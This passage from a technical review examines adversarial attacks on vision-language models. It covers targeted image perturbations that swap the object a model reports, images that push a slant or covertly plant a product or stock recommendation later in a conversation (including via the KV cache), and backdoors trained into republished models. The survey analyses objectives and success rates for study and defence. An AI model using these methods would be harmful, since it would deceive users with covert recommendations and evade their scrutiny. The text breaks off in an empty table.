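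Comparing only the average of the tokens would be too lenient. If each token were a single number, an altered image with tokens 1 and 9 would have the same average as a target image with tokens 5 and 5, though neither token matches. The language model reads every token, and any token that has not moved to its target may still carry information about the source image.

Qwen3-VL, their main test model, has four sets of tokens to align: the usual visual tokens and the three sets of encoder features that go directly into the language model's first layers. An attack that aligned only the usual tokens would leave three other routes by which the source image could reach the language model. Zhang and colleagues call each set a stream. With fₛ,ᵢ(x) for the token at position i in stream s, and N for the number of positions, their objective is:

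- Choose δ to maximise the average of cos(fₛ,ᵢ(x + δ), fₛ,ᵢ(x_target)) over the 4 streams and N positions, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attack can bring the tokens closer but generally can't make them match exactly, because one position covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 pixel values, while the four streams together hold 16,384 numbers for it.

The image also passes through preprocessing software before it becomes tokens. If any preprocessing operation isn't differentiable, the attacker can't compute a gradient for the original pixels. The attacker can alter the preprocessed values, but then has to turn them back into an image file, and rounding or resizing may wipe out changes of only a few steps. Zhang and colleagues instead rewrote the preprocessing as a differentiable function and optimised the pixels directly.

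They ran 500 steps with Adam, rounded the resulting image to whole pixel values and saved it without compression, at a size that the model's software does not change. Resizing or compressing the image might stop the attack from working, but they did not test this.

### Naming the target and denying the source

A description that mentions the target may still mention the source, so Zhang and colleagues used a stricter criterion. They asked the model three questions, each in a new conversation. An attack succeeded only if the model named the target as the main object, said that the target was in the image and said that the source was not. An altered dog photograph that made the model say "cat" but also confirm that there was a dog counted as a failure. All answers also had to be valid language. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

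On 469 pairs of photographs, TokRA met this criterion in 38.2% of cases with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and in 72% with a budget of 16/255. An output-space attack met it in about 24% of cases at 4/255 and stayed at that rate as the budget grew.

The way they ran the output-space attack probably explains part of this plateau. They optimised it only for the question about the main object and stopped as soon as the target's name ranked first at every position. Such an attack rarely needs a larger budget, and its loss doesn't reward denying that the source object is present. Optimising the answers to the other two questions as well would have made the comparison fairer. The comparison still supports the narrower point that making a model name a cat doesn't make it deny that the dog is there.

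Models begin to report the target well before they stop reporting the source. At 2/255, TokRA made Qwen3-VL confirm the target in 35.0% of cases but met the full criterion in only 8.7%. At 4/255, the figures were 80.6% and 38.2%.

Video needed even smaller changes. On 128 pairs of five-second clips, TokRA met the criterion in 35.9% of cases at 1/255, a budget that produced almost no complete replacements on images. The clips and the photographs come from different datasets, which may account for some of the difference. The number of tokens doesn't seem to matter much, since success at 2/255 stayed between 55% and 63% as the number of sampled frames rose from 4 to 20. Another possible reason is that Qwen3-VL processes frames in pairs. A still image fills a pair by itself, but in a video two separate frames share one, so the attacker can change twice as many pixel values for each token.

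The video attack alters only the frames that the model's software samples, so the attacker must know the sampling rate. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the changes survive re-encoding, which video sites routinely apply.

When replacement is incomplete, the model often combines the two pictures into one plausible scene, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic fusion. In one example, the model described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps of the source photograph. In another, they altered a film clip to resemble a video of someone peeling a potato, and the model described a person peeling something with a knife, but outdoors and with the woman and watermark from the film. Asked for the main object, it named a banana, which appears in neither video.

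Fusion can make even a failed attack misleading, because a coherent description gives the reader no hint of a conflict. Fusion also occurs in attacks that meet the strict criterion, as in the example of the cat on the steps. However, the evidence for fusion consists of individual examples. Zhang and colleagues counted partial replacements (42.4% of image pairs at 4/255), but a model that confirms both a dog and a cat in separate conversations may not have merged them into one scene.

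### Weak attacks and robust models

When an attack rarely succeeds, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. Zhang and colleagues' results on Qwen3-VL help to distinguish these explanations, because they ran several attacks with the same 469 pairs, budget (4/255) and criterion. One was PA-Attack, an existing untargeted attack on the encoder, which they adapted to aim at a target image. The others were variants of TokRA that differ only in the features they align.

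| Features aligned | Names the target | Confirms the target | Meets the strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's last layer (adapted PA-Attack) | 0.4% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Main stream only | 22.2% | 45.6% | 12.6% |
| All four streams (TokRA) | 54.2% | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| All four streams, before the projector | 62.5% | 89.6% | 47.1% |
| The three additional streams only | 64.4% | 89.8% | 50.1% |

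Even at 16/255, PA-Attack never met the criterion on images, though it made the model deny the source in 31% of cases. Someone who had tried only the first attack might have concluded that the model was immune. The model was equally robust in every row, so the differences come from the attacks.

The table also complicates the case for TokRA. Aligning three streams works better than aligning all four, so the attack doesn't need to match everything the language model receives. The three additional streams come from earlier layers of the encoder, which may be easier to steer, and changing those layers also changes the later ones. PA-Attack's failure doesn't show that tokens must match by position, either. The paper's main text says that PA-Attack doesn't match them this way, but the appendix explains that the adapted version does. It more likely failed because it aligned only one layer and because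 each of its steps was as large as the whole 4/255 budget, which makes fine adjustments difficult.

The results on Qwen2.5-VL support the same conclusion, though less clearly, because the two attacks were tested on different model sizes. On the 3-billion-parameter version, Zini and colleagues' attack succeeded in 9.2% of cases at 13/255 and 25.0% at 51/255. On the 7-billion-parameter version, TokRA succeeded in 33.0% at 4/255 and 66.1% at 8/255. Zini and colleagues note that the 3-billion and 72-billion versions share a vision encoder, so the 7-billion version presumably has it too, but the language models differ.

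Neither criterion is clearly harder to meet than the other. Zhang and colleagues required the model to deny the source, while Zini and colleagues instead required a free description to match that of the target image. Zini and colleagues drew their image pairs at random, whereas Zhang and colleagues included pairs of closely related categories. TokRA also ran ten times as many steps and used a different loss, optimiser and set of features.

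The comparison involves too many differences to show which one mattered. It does suggest that Zini and colleagues' figures are weak evidence of how robust Qwen2.5-VL is. A smaller language model is unlikely to account for most of the gap, since the less successful attack had more than six times the budget.

A third paper, *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026), proposes a different explanation for low success. The researchers altered 200 photographs, with a budget of 16/255, to make the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL mention a coconut, and succeeded with 38. They tracked the rank of "coconut" in the model's vocabulary at successive layers. As the image entered the language model, the attack had raised the word's rank by broadly similar amounts whether or not it went on to succeed. By the last layer, the word ranked lower in the failed cases than it did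 for the unaltered images. The researchers conclude that the language model, rather than the encoder, determines whether an attack succeeds.

TokRA's results make this hard to accept as a general explanation. On the same model, with half the budget, TokRA made the language model confirm the target in 96.4% of cases. Arokiaraj and colleagues defined their 153 "resistant" images as those on which the first stage of the optimisation failed to reduce the loss enough. Of the 47 images on which that stage succeeded, 38 (81%) produced the target word. These results look more like an attack that often failed to converge than a language model that resisted it.

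One of their measurements is probably wrong. They report that "coconut", as the second word of the caption, ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 photographs, altered or not, and they call this a constant of the architecture. But a model whose choice of noun didn't depend on the photograph at all couldn't describe photographs, so the image probably didn't reach the model in that test.

TokRA did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps, although output-space attacks easily force that model to produce exact sentences. A low success rate for one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, even when the attack works well on other models.

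### Attacks on the projector

The Q-Former, the projector used in BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, condenses the image into 32 vectors called query outputs, each of which tends to capture a different aspect of the picture. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this separation to change one detail and leave the others alone.

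Their attack, IPGA, works on a public Q-Former that its developers had trained on pairs of images and texts but not yet connected to a language model. That training rewarded the Q-Former for matching images with their captions and for helping to generate the captions. IPGA reuses the same objectives with the attacker's text in place of the true caption, so it needs no target image. A second version, IPGA-R, adds a term that preserves the rest of the picture. It picks the three query outputs most similar to the target text and holds the other 29 near their original values:

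- Choose δ to minimise L_IPGA + λ · (the sum of ‖qᵢ(x + δ) − qᵢ(x)‖² over the other 29 query outputs).

L_IPGA is the loss of the basic attack, qᵢ(x) is the i-th query output for image x, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

Cao and colleagues tested both versions at 8/255 on 1,065 images, each with one question to attack and one unrelated question. They kept only images for which every model had answered both questions correctly before the attack. On BLIP-2, IPGA-R produced the attacker's answer in 83.3% of cases and left 85.2% of the unrelated answers correct. Without the preserving term, the figures were 83.0% and 80.6%. An earlier attack, Chain-of-Attack, scored 81.7% and 60.9%, so most of the improvement over it comes from the basic attack rather than the preserving term.

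The term helps less on LLaVA, which has no Q-Former. There it raised the share of unrelated questions answered correctly from 74.7% to 76.7% and lowered the attack's success rate from 66.3% to 65.5%.

The remaining damage is considerable. If each unrelated question on BLIP-2 independently has a 14.8% chance of failing, a user who asks five has a 55% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

IPGA computes gradients through the same vision encoder that the victim uses, but never through the victim's own projector or language model, so it is not a white-box attack on the models in these tests. IPGA takes 61 seconds per image and IPGA-R takes 73, compared with 22 to 26 seconds for two attacks that use only the encoders, but the extra computation makes the attack more precise.

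### Learned starting points

An attacker with many images to alter can also save time by not starting each optimisation from scratch. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, SPARK, to predict a perturbation from a source and a target image. An ordinary gradient attack then refines it. They call this amortised initialisation because the heavy computation of a single training run is spread over all later attacks.

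Shahgir and colleagues tested SPARK on transfer attacks with a budget of 16/255. They computed gradients on three public encoders and averaged the success rates over six open VLMs that the attack had not optimised against. The strongest existing method succeeded in 61.6% of cases after 300 steps when it started from random noise, and in 63.4% after 50 steps when it started from SPARK's proposals. The proposals alone succeeded in 53.4% of cases, using about 1/150 of the computation of a 300-step attack. The same approach might speed up a white-box attack on a single known encoder, but Shahgir and colleagues didn't test this.

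The proposals are less reliable on unfamiliar pictures. Without refinement, their success rate fell to 40.8% on categories absent from the training data and 19.9% on photographs from another dataset. Refining them for 300 steps recovered much of the loss, raising the rates to 66.6% and 52.0%.

Training the network took as much computation as about 230,000 full runs of the three-encoder attack. Shahgir and colleagues calculate that after about 22,000 images, the network has saved as much computation as its training took, but this figure is for an attack with five encoders, which needs much more computation. By the same arithmetic, the three-encoder attack would have to process about 278,000 images to make up for the training. An attacker who wants only a few adversarial images would do better to run the extra steps, unless someone has already published a trained network, as Shahgir and colleagues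 have.

Users of a published network are also limited to the perturbation budget it was trained for. When Shahgir and colleagues scaled down or clipped proposals made for a budget of 16/255 to fit 8/255, at most 5.3% succeeded. Proposals from a network trained for 8/255 succeeded 22.1% of the time. Refining them for 300 steps raised this to 25.4%, compared with 22.5% when refinement started from random.

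## Altered images that leave ordinary answers intact

The attacks described so far also disturb answers the attacker isn't targeting. Cao and colleagues' preserving term reduced the damage, but it protects ordinary answers only indirectly, through the projector's outputs. An attacker can also optimise directly for the ordinary answers along with the harmful one.

### Two conditions for success

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, consider a person who asks a VLM about a picture that someone else has altered, such as a share-price chart on a web page. (They are not the group that built TokRA.) Write y for the model's answer to a question q about the altered image x + δ, and z for the attacker's aim, such as a positive tone. The attack succeeds only if two conditions hold:

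- α(y, z) = 1: the answer satisfies the aim.
- β(q, x + δ, y) = 1: the answer is an apt reply to the question about the image.

Suppose the chart shows a price fall in March, the user asks what happened that month, and the attacker wants a positive tone. "The price dipped, a healthy pause before further growth" answers the question in that tone. "What a wonderful chart!" is positive but doesn't answer the question, while "It fell by 12%" answers it without the positive tone.

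Both conditions are yes-or-no judgements, so they have no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore collect example answers that meet both and train the image to make those answers likely:

1. ChatGPT writes 100 questions about the main object in the image.
2. ChatGPT answers each question in the way the attacker wants, for instance with a positive spin.
3. A classifier or another language model checks the answers. If fewer than 80% satisfy the aim, the process starts again.
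4. PGD optimises the image on 40 of the question-answer pairs. The other 60 questions are for testing.

With L for the loss on one pair, the objective is:

- Choose δ to minimise the average of L(x + δ, qᵢ, yᵢ) over the 40 training pairs, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Bailey and colleagues' objective for image hijacks has the same form. Because every yᵢ answers its own question, a fixed reply is a poor solution. With two training questions, an image that makes the model give the first question's answer to both might give that answer a probability of 0.98 and the second question's proper answer a probability of 0.01. The average loss is then (0.02 + 4.61)/2 ≈ 2.31. An image that gives each question's own answer a probability of only 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The optimisation therefore favours images that let the question determine the content of the answer. The 40 target answers have little in common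 except the picture they describe and the attacker's tone, so the image has to add that tone.

An image trained this way works much like a hidden instruction. Bailey and colleagues train some images to match the model's own response to a written instruction, so those images can't make the model do anything it wouldn't do when told to in writing. Images trained on answers that ChatGPT wrote don't have this limit.

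### Results on three older models

The tests used 15 photographs, 12 aims and the open models MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, each with a 13-billion-parameter language model. The perturbation budget was 32/255, eight times the 4/255 common in other work. Altering each image took 2,000 steps, or 1 to 3.5 hours depending on the model. The table gives results for seven of the aims. Each cell shows the percentage of answers that satisfied the aim under three conditions: the unaltered image alone, the unaltered image with a written instruction, and the altered image.

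| Aim | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative tone | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Informal style | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Advertising sentence | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
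| Web address | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

The attack clearly works in some cases, but it is unreliable. LLaVA's negative answers rose only from 3% to 5%, which is hard to distinguish from no effect with 15 images. InstructBLIP gave fewer negative answers to images trained to produce them than to the unaltered images. Two of the aims missing from the table, English and a formal style, can't be used to judge the attack, because at least 94% of answers already satisfied them without it.

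Zhang and colleagues conclude that the altered images work about as well as written instructions. This overstates the images' performance for an informal style, where the instruction did far better on two of the three models. Written instructions are also sometimes a weak standard for comparison, since InstructBLIP seems to have misunderstood several of them. When told to be formal, it gave formal answers 13% of the time, down from 94%.

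More surprisingly, an altered image sometimes succeeds where a written instruction fails. LLaVA almost never answered in Spanish when told to, but did so for 21% of questions about the altered images. The researchers conjecture that LLaVA's training on image descriptions suppressed abilities that its underlying language model still has, and that the altered images recover them. That may be right, but they tried only one wording of the instruction for each aim, while the optimiser had 2,000 steps to improve each image. A search over wordings might have narrowed the gap.

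Smaller budgets weaken the attack. On MiniGPT-4, halving the budget to 16/255 cut positive answers from 44% to 26% and negative ones from 33% to 27%. The attack at 16/255 probably raised the share of positive answers by 8 points, from 18% without an attack. The paper's main results give that 18% baseline. Its comparison of budgets gives 8% instead, but only 18% makes the positive, negative and neutral shares add up to 100%. Images trained for a neutral tone at 16/255 produced 54% neutral answers, compared with 66% for unaltered images.

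The researchers also tried limiting the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With a limit of 24, 83% of answers were positive, more than with the written instruction. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image has 224 × 224 pixels, changing every value by 16/255 also gives a total of about 24. Allowing larger changes in some places seems to have helped a great deal, although they may also be easier to see.

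### How much of the picture survives

Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each response answered the question and was relevant to the main object in the image. They also measured the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for the original and altered images. For comparison, they ran both checks on images made with the same budget of 32/255 by an earlier jailbreak attack, which trains an image to make a fixed set of harmful texts likely.

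| | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant answers, unaltered image | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Relevant answers, self-interpreting image | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Relevant answers, jailbreak image | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity to original, unrelated image | 0.535 | 0.230 | 0.181 |
| Similarity to original, jailbreak image | 0.393 | 0.311 | 0.162 |
| Similarity to original, self-interpreting image | 0.580 | 0.335 | 0.269 |
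| Similarity to original, harmlessly edited image | 0.685 | 0.414 | 0.427 |

A model can lose its normal function even when the pixel change is small. The jailbreak images and the self-interpreting images stayed within the same limit on pixel changes and differed mainly in what they were optimized for. The jailbreak objective included no answers to questions about the picture, and the model didn't answer such questions when given the jailbreak images.

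A high relevance rate doesn't show that an attack worked, because failed attacks also leave answers relevant. On LLaVA, 97% of the answers about images trained for tone were relevant, but most of the images meant to sound negative had hardly any effect. Relevance is more informative where the attack usually succeeded. MiniGPT-4 answered 80% of questions in Spanish, and 98% of its answers about the images trained for language were relevant. The paper doesn't report how often answers met both conditions, but if the 98% applies to the Spanish images too, at least 78% did. On the same assumption, between 40% and 44% of the model's answers about images trained for a positive tone were both positive and relevant. A relevant answer can still be false, such as a wrong statement about a price chart.

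The similarity scores are weaker evidence that the altered images leave ordinary answers intact. On MiniGPT-4, the altered images scored 0.580 and unrelated photographs scored 0.535, a difference within the spread of the measurements. Harmless edits, such as compression, blurring and flipping, scored 0.685. The paper's defence tests give 0.860 for what appears to be the same comparison, which would put the altered images even closer to unrelated ones.

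Yet MiniGPT-4 could still recognise what the altered images showed. When asked whether the correct label described the image, it agreed for 67% of the altered images and 69% of the unaltered ones. InstructBLIP's agreement fell further, from 93% to 83%. On LLaVA, the jailbreak images were nearly as close to the originals as the self-interpreting ones (0.311 against 0.335), but produced no relevant answers. Apparently an image's features can change a lot while the answers stay relevant, provided the features change in the right direction. An attacker who optimises the answers directly may therefore have more freedom than one who tries to keep the features unchanged.

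### Waiting for one topic

A self-interpreting image is meant to change the tone of every answer. Schlarmann and Hein's 2023 attack forced one output in reply to one question. Their later attack, Visual Memory Injection (VMI), changes the answer on one topic and leaves most of a conversation unaffected. They describe it in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026).

The attack exploits the fact that chat software usually keeps an uploaded photograph's visual tokens in the model's input for the rest of the conversation. The photograph can still influence an answer twenty questions later, even if nobody has mentioned it since.

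In a typical case, the attacker posts an attractive picture of a little-known landmark. A user shows it to an assistant and asks where it is. The assistant answers correctly, then replies normally to later questions about email, coffee or sleep. When the user asks which shares to buy, it recommends the attacker's choice. A backdoor in a model's weights has a similar effect, but here the model is unmodified and the image causes the hidden behaviour.

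The attacker doesn't know how long the conversation will last or what it will cover, so VMI uses two techniques, benign anchoring and context-cycling.

Benign anchoring adds a term for the first exchange, which rewards a normal answer to an ordinary question about the picture. For landmarks, this is the name and location. For everyday photographs, it is the caption that the model gives for the unaltered image. A second term rewards the attacker's answer to the trigger question later on. Write cₖ for all the questions and answers before turn k. The objective is:

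- Choose δ to maximise log p(y_anchor | q_anchor, x + δ) + log p(y_target | cₖ, q_trigger, x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Context-cycling changes k during the optimisation. At first k = 2, so the trigger question comes straight after the anchor exchange. Five steps later, the software inserts an unrelated question and its normal answer between them. It adds another such pair every five steps until the conversation has eight turns, then returns to k = 2. There are seven lengths, so each gets about 286 of the 2,000 steps.

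The objective never scores the model's answers to the unrelated questions, which appear only as fixed text presented as the model's earlier replies. Only the anchor term, the model's existing behavior or the example set by the normal replies already in the conversation can keep those answers normal.

### Testing whole conversations

Schlarmann and Hein attacked Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters), Qwen3-VL (8 billion) and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (8 billion) with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used 20 landmark photographs and 20 everyday ones. The four target outputs were a recommendation to buy GameStop shares, an endorsement of a "National Freedom Party", and recommendations of a Motorola phone and an "Apple iCar", which doesn't exist.

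Test conversations had up to 27 turns: the anchor question, 25 unrelated questions and the trigger. The model generated every reply with the altered image in its context. There were three sets of 25 questions. One included the six questions used in the optimisation. The other two were new, and one of them was a continuous discussion of holiday plans.

An attack counted as successful only if the answer to the trigger question contained the target's name, without a refusal or a competing recommendation, and none of the earlier replies contained words associated with the target. An image that made the model recommend GameStop in every reply would therefore fail.

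The paper shows its success rates only in graphs, without exact figures. It reports some successes for every combination of model and target, including in conversations with more than 10,000 tokens between the image and the trigger. Success fell slightly when the researchers reworded both the anchor and the trigger questions. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than Qwen2.5-VL. In one conversation, Qwen3-VL recommended an Apple desktop computer as the user's new car but then pointed out that the computer was not a vehicle.

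Even a moderate success rate may be enough for an attacker, who can test many images privately and post only the ones that work. The altered images kept most of their effect on two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL.

The joint criterion detects leaks of the target well but doesn't measure the quality of the other answers. To check this, Schlarmann and Hein showed four people 28 ordinary replies from successful conversations, and the participants called 95.2% of them helpful. At that rate, if each reply were independent of the others, there would be only a 29% chance that 25 replies were all helpful. The study has no comparison with the unaltered images, so some of the unhelpful replies may have nothing to do with the attack.

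Some of the published conversations show side effects. When a user asked Qwen2.5-VL how to organise an email inbox, it began by explaining that the picture couldn't be used for this. When asked for affordable holiday destinations in Europe, it suggested Seville, where the photographed landmark stands, and mentioned the landmark again. Neither reply contains a forbidden word, so both count as normal. An attentive user might find them odd but would be unlikely to suspect that someone had tampered with the photograph.

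### What each term contributes

Schlarmann and Hein compared four versions of the attack on Qwen3-VL, all with GameStop as the target.

| Version | Rewards a normal first answer | Conversation used in optimisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single target | No | Trigger question only | Fails almost completely after the first turn |
| Anchoring only | Yes | No unrelated questions | Better in very short conversations |
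| Anchoring and fixed context | Yes | Always eight turns | Much better across lengths |
| Full VMI | Yes | Cycles from two to eight turns | Best, especially after several turns |

The researchers also plotted the two halves of the joint criterion separately for the holiday conversations. The single-target version sometimes produced the recommendation, but it also leaked it into other replies most often. Anchoring reduced the leaks considerably but did not make the attack last longer. Training on longer conversations made the attack last longer, and cycling through different lengths raised target success further without causing more leaks than the fixed context.

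Leaks hardly became more common as conversations grew longer, so they usually occur early. An attacker could therefore discard most leaking images after a few test questions.

Increasing optimisation from 500 to 2,000 steps raised success at almost every length, but 8,000 steps brought no consistent further gain, and success on the holiday questions fell. The researchers interpret this as overfitting, meaning the image had become too specialised for the few conversations used to train it.

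### When the image is no longer visible

In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found that the original VMI attack never succeeded on Qwen3-VL if the model could no longer attend to the image when the trigger question arrived. They then developed a version that works even in that case, and they report figures for both attack success and the quality of ordinary answers.

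A language model stores intermediate results for every token it processes in a key-value (KV) cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. To save memory, software may delete the cache entries for the image but keep those for the text that followed. The model computed the text entries while the image's entries were still in the cache, so they may contain information about the image.

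The new attack, P-VMI, keeps the anchor term but computes the target term with the image hidden. The gradient can then reach the pixels only through the cached entries for the later text. The image disappears either just before the trigger question (late removal) or, in a harder setting, right after the first answer (early removal). With a budget of 8/255, P-VMI succeeded in roughly 80–90% of conversations about landmarks and 40–60% of those about everyday photographs. The two groups of photographs had different targets, so either the pictures or the targets could explain the gap.

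Dobre and colleagues swapped caches to confirm where the influence was stored. They kept the text of a conversation fixed and recomputed its cache with either the altered or the unaltered photograph. A cache computed with the unaltered photograph never produced the target. They also gave conversations generated with the unaltered photograph a cache computed with the altered one. Among cases where the normal attack had worked, this produced the target 57% of the time for images trained for late removal and 92% for images trained for early removal. Someone reading the whole transcript would therefore find no explanation for the recommendation.

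The attack degraded ordinary answers more than the keyword criterion suggests. A language model graded each reply from 0 to 1 against the unattacked model's reply. With only the anchor and target terms, the average grade in late-removal conversations with the phone target was 0.46, so one normal answer at the start was evidently not enough to protect the rest.

Dobre and colleagues therefore added a term for the ordinary replies themselves:

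- L = L_base + 0.3 · KL(p_clean ‖ p_altered)

L_base is the loss for the anchor and target terms. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. Here it compares the model's token probabilities for the unaltered and altered images over the first 30 tokens of each ordinary reply. This version of the attack, which also differed in several other settings, raised the average grade for the phone target from 0.46 to 0.92 under late removal.

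The P-VMI attack on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which has no separate vision encoder, included a similar term. It succeeded in more than 90% of conversations with up to three ordinary questions and in 73% after six. After six questions, the lowest-graded reply in each conversation averaged 0.97, compared with 1.00 for the unattacked model.

The strictest test involved compaction, in which software replaces a long conversation with a summary written by the model. When the software kept the summary's cache and the image stayed visible until the model wrote the summary, the attack succeeded in 89% of conversations by the keyword criterion. The rate fell to 64.4% when Dobre and colleagues also required a coherent recommendation, a grade above zero for every ordinary reply and a fully coherent summary. When the image was visible only during the first answer, the rates were 70% by the keyword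 criterion and 56.8% with the added requirements.

Even these stricter rates are biased upward, because the researchers trained three images for each case and kept the one that did best on the test conversations. However, the automatic judge treated some short, repetitive summaries too harshly, which lowers the rates. In one conversation that met the keyword criterion, the summary repeated the same few words until it reached the length limit.

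### Does preserving answers use up the budget?

Results may be weak because each behaviour that an attack must preserve rules out some of the fixed set of images permitted for a given ε. The best remaining image can be no better at producing the target than the best image in the full set, and may be worse.

The linear toy model shows when preserving other answers substantially weakens an attack. Moving all 150,528 pixel values by 4/255 raised the score of the attacker's answer by 2.36. Suppose the attacker also wants to keep the score for a second question unchanged, and that score depends on the same pixels through its own weights, again +0.001 or −0.001. If the signs of the two sets of weights are unrelated, they agree for about half of the pixel values, so the effects on the second score almost cancel out and the attacker can preserve it while giving up almost none of the 2.36 increase.

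If the signs agree for 90% of the values, the attacker can use the remaining 10% to raise the first score and lower the second, but can use the 90% only enough to bring the second back to its original level. The first score then rises by at most 0.47. In this toy example, how much the preserved answers limit the attack depends less on their number than on how closely they are tied to the answer being changed. Producing several new behaviours at once also weakens the effect on each. An attacker who wants to raise two unrelated scores equally can raise each by only 1.18.

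Real models are not linear, and the published ablations only partly support the budget explanation. On Qwen3-VL, the full VMI objective has more requirements than the single-target version, yet it produced the target more often. This is not a clean test, because the extra conversations also optimize the image to work at later turns. Cao and colleagues' preserving term provides a cleaner test. Adding it left attack success practically unchanged on BLIP-2 and lowered it by less than a point on LLaVA.

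Dobre and colleagues report the clearest sign that preserving ordinary replies can make an attack less successful. Under late removal, the KL term improved the ordinary replies for all four targets and left attack success largely unchanged. Under early removal, it lowered success from 62% to 32% for the car and from 50% to 18% for the phone, without consistently improving the ordinary replies. Perhaps preservation reduces attack success mainly when the task is already difficult.

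However, the two versions also differed in their number of steps, training questions, reply lengths and trigger wordings, and in how the researchers chose the final image. Any of these could have contributed to the drop. The researchers describe the trade-off between clean, detailed ordinary replies and a reliable attack as unresolved.

Other results suggest that the limiting factor is the amount of training rather than the pixel budget. Dobre and colleagues trained images on conversations with up to 6 or up to 12 ordinary questions, increasing the number of steps in proportion. After 100 turns, the best of three attempts still worked for 50% of photographs with the shorter training and 85% with the longer. Both used a budget of 8/255, so the images trained on up to 6 questions had not reached the best result possible within it. Training on up to 20 questions brought no further improvement,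 perhaps because the budget was too small or the optimiser too weak.

The toy example also suggests that the answers closest to the trigger are the hardest to preserve. If an image promotes an imaginary car, an answer about coffee should be easier to preserve than one about choosing a used car. One of Schlarmann and Hein's test sets includes a question about choosing a used car, along with others about electric vehicles and voting systems, but the paper doesn't report leaks for each question.

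A direct test would keep the training procedure the same while varying both ε and the questions whose answers the attacker tries to preserve. If pixels are the limiting factor, each added question should reduce attack success by less as ε grows, and questions close to the trigger should reduce it most. If the optimiser or the training conversations are the limiting factor, a larger ε should make little difference.

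## Altered models that keep their ordinary performance

An attacker can alter a model once instead of optimising each image separately, as image attacks usually require. They download an open model, train it to respond to a trigger and republish it, perhaps as a version that reads receipts better. This backdoor is then present for everyone who runs the republished model. The trigger may be a small patch on a photograph, a faint pattern spread across it or a word in the question.

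An altered copy of a model has to score about as well as the original, or few people will use it. The attacker controls the training, so they can include ordinary behaviour in the training objective, much as Dobre and colleagues did for replies to an altered image.

### The training objective

Write θ₀ for the original parameters and θ for the new ones. Attacks of this kind combine some or all of three terms:

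- Choose θ to minimise a · L_trigger + b · L_clean + c · KL(p_θ₀ ‖ p_θ).

L_trigger is the loss on inputs that contain the trigger, with the attacker's text as the target output. L_clean is the ordinary training loss on inputs without the trigger. The KL divergence measures how much the token probabilities of the original and altered models differ on the same clean input. Knowledge distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities.

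L_clean and the KL term both protect ordinary answers, but L_clean trains the model to match the attacker's examples, while the KL term keeps it close to its original behaviour, including the probabilities it gave to less likely answers. Suppose the original model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "crimson" 0.1 for the colour of a car, and the answer in the attacker's training example is "red". If the new model shifts to 0.99 and 0.01, the clean loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.144. The difference matters because the attacker may have only a few thousand examples, which can't cover everything the original model does.

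If a is too low, the model never learns the trigger. If it is too high, the model may produce the attacker's text even without the trigger, since that also satisfies L_trigger. If b is too low, only the KL term protects ordinary answers. If it is too high, the model picks up patterns from the attacker's small dataset, such as very short captions. If c is too low, the model can lose abilities that the dataset doesn't exercise. If it is too high, the new model stays so close to the original that the backdoor can't form.

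That last failure can occur even though the KL term applies only to inputs without the trigger. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels covers less than 1% of a 224 × 224 image, so the model's features for the photograph with and without the patch are likely to be similar, and a weight change that alters one answer tends to alter the other.

### VLOOD, one component at a time

In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) developed an attack called VLOOD for an attacker who has a model but not its training data. They randomly selected 3,000 image-text pairs from a public dataset different from their test dataset. In a copy of each pair, they pasted a small square of random noise somewhere on the image and inserted a fixed five-word phrase into the text. After training, the model should describe ordinary images as before, and should describe images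 containing the square correctly but with the phrase added.

Their main victim was BLIP-2, which they had first fine-tuned for the task. The attack changes the Q-Former, BLIP-2's projector, and leaves the vision encoder and the language model as they were. VLOOD adds three components to the ordinary losses:

- Clean knowledge preservation (CKP) is the KL term above.
- Conceptual consistency preservation (CCP) applies to triggered examples. It adds up the absolute differences between the model's predicted embedding for each token and the embedding of the correct token, averages these sums over the tokens to get S, and uses 1/(1 + e^−S) as the loss.
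- Dynamic weighting gives the clean losses a weight of 1 − λ and the triggered losses a weight of λ. After each pass through the data, λ changes so that whichever group the model handles worse counts for more.

The table shows what each component did on Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs. Caption scores are CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption matches the ones people wrote for the same image.

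| Training | Caption score, ordinary images | Phrase appears, ordinary images | Caption score, triggered images | Phrase appears, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
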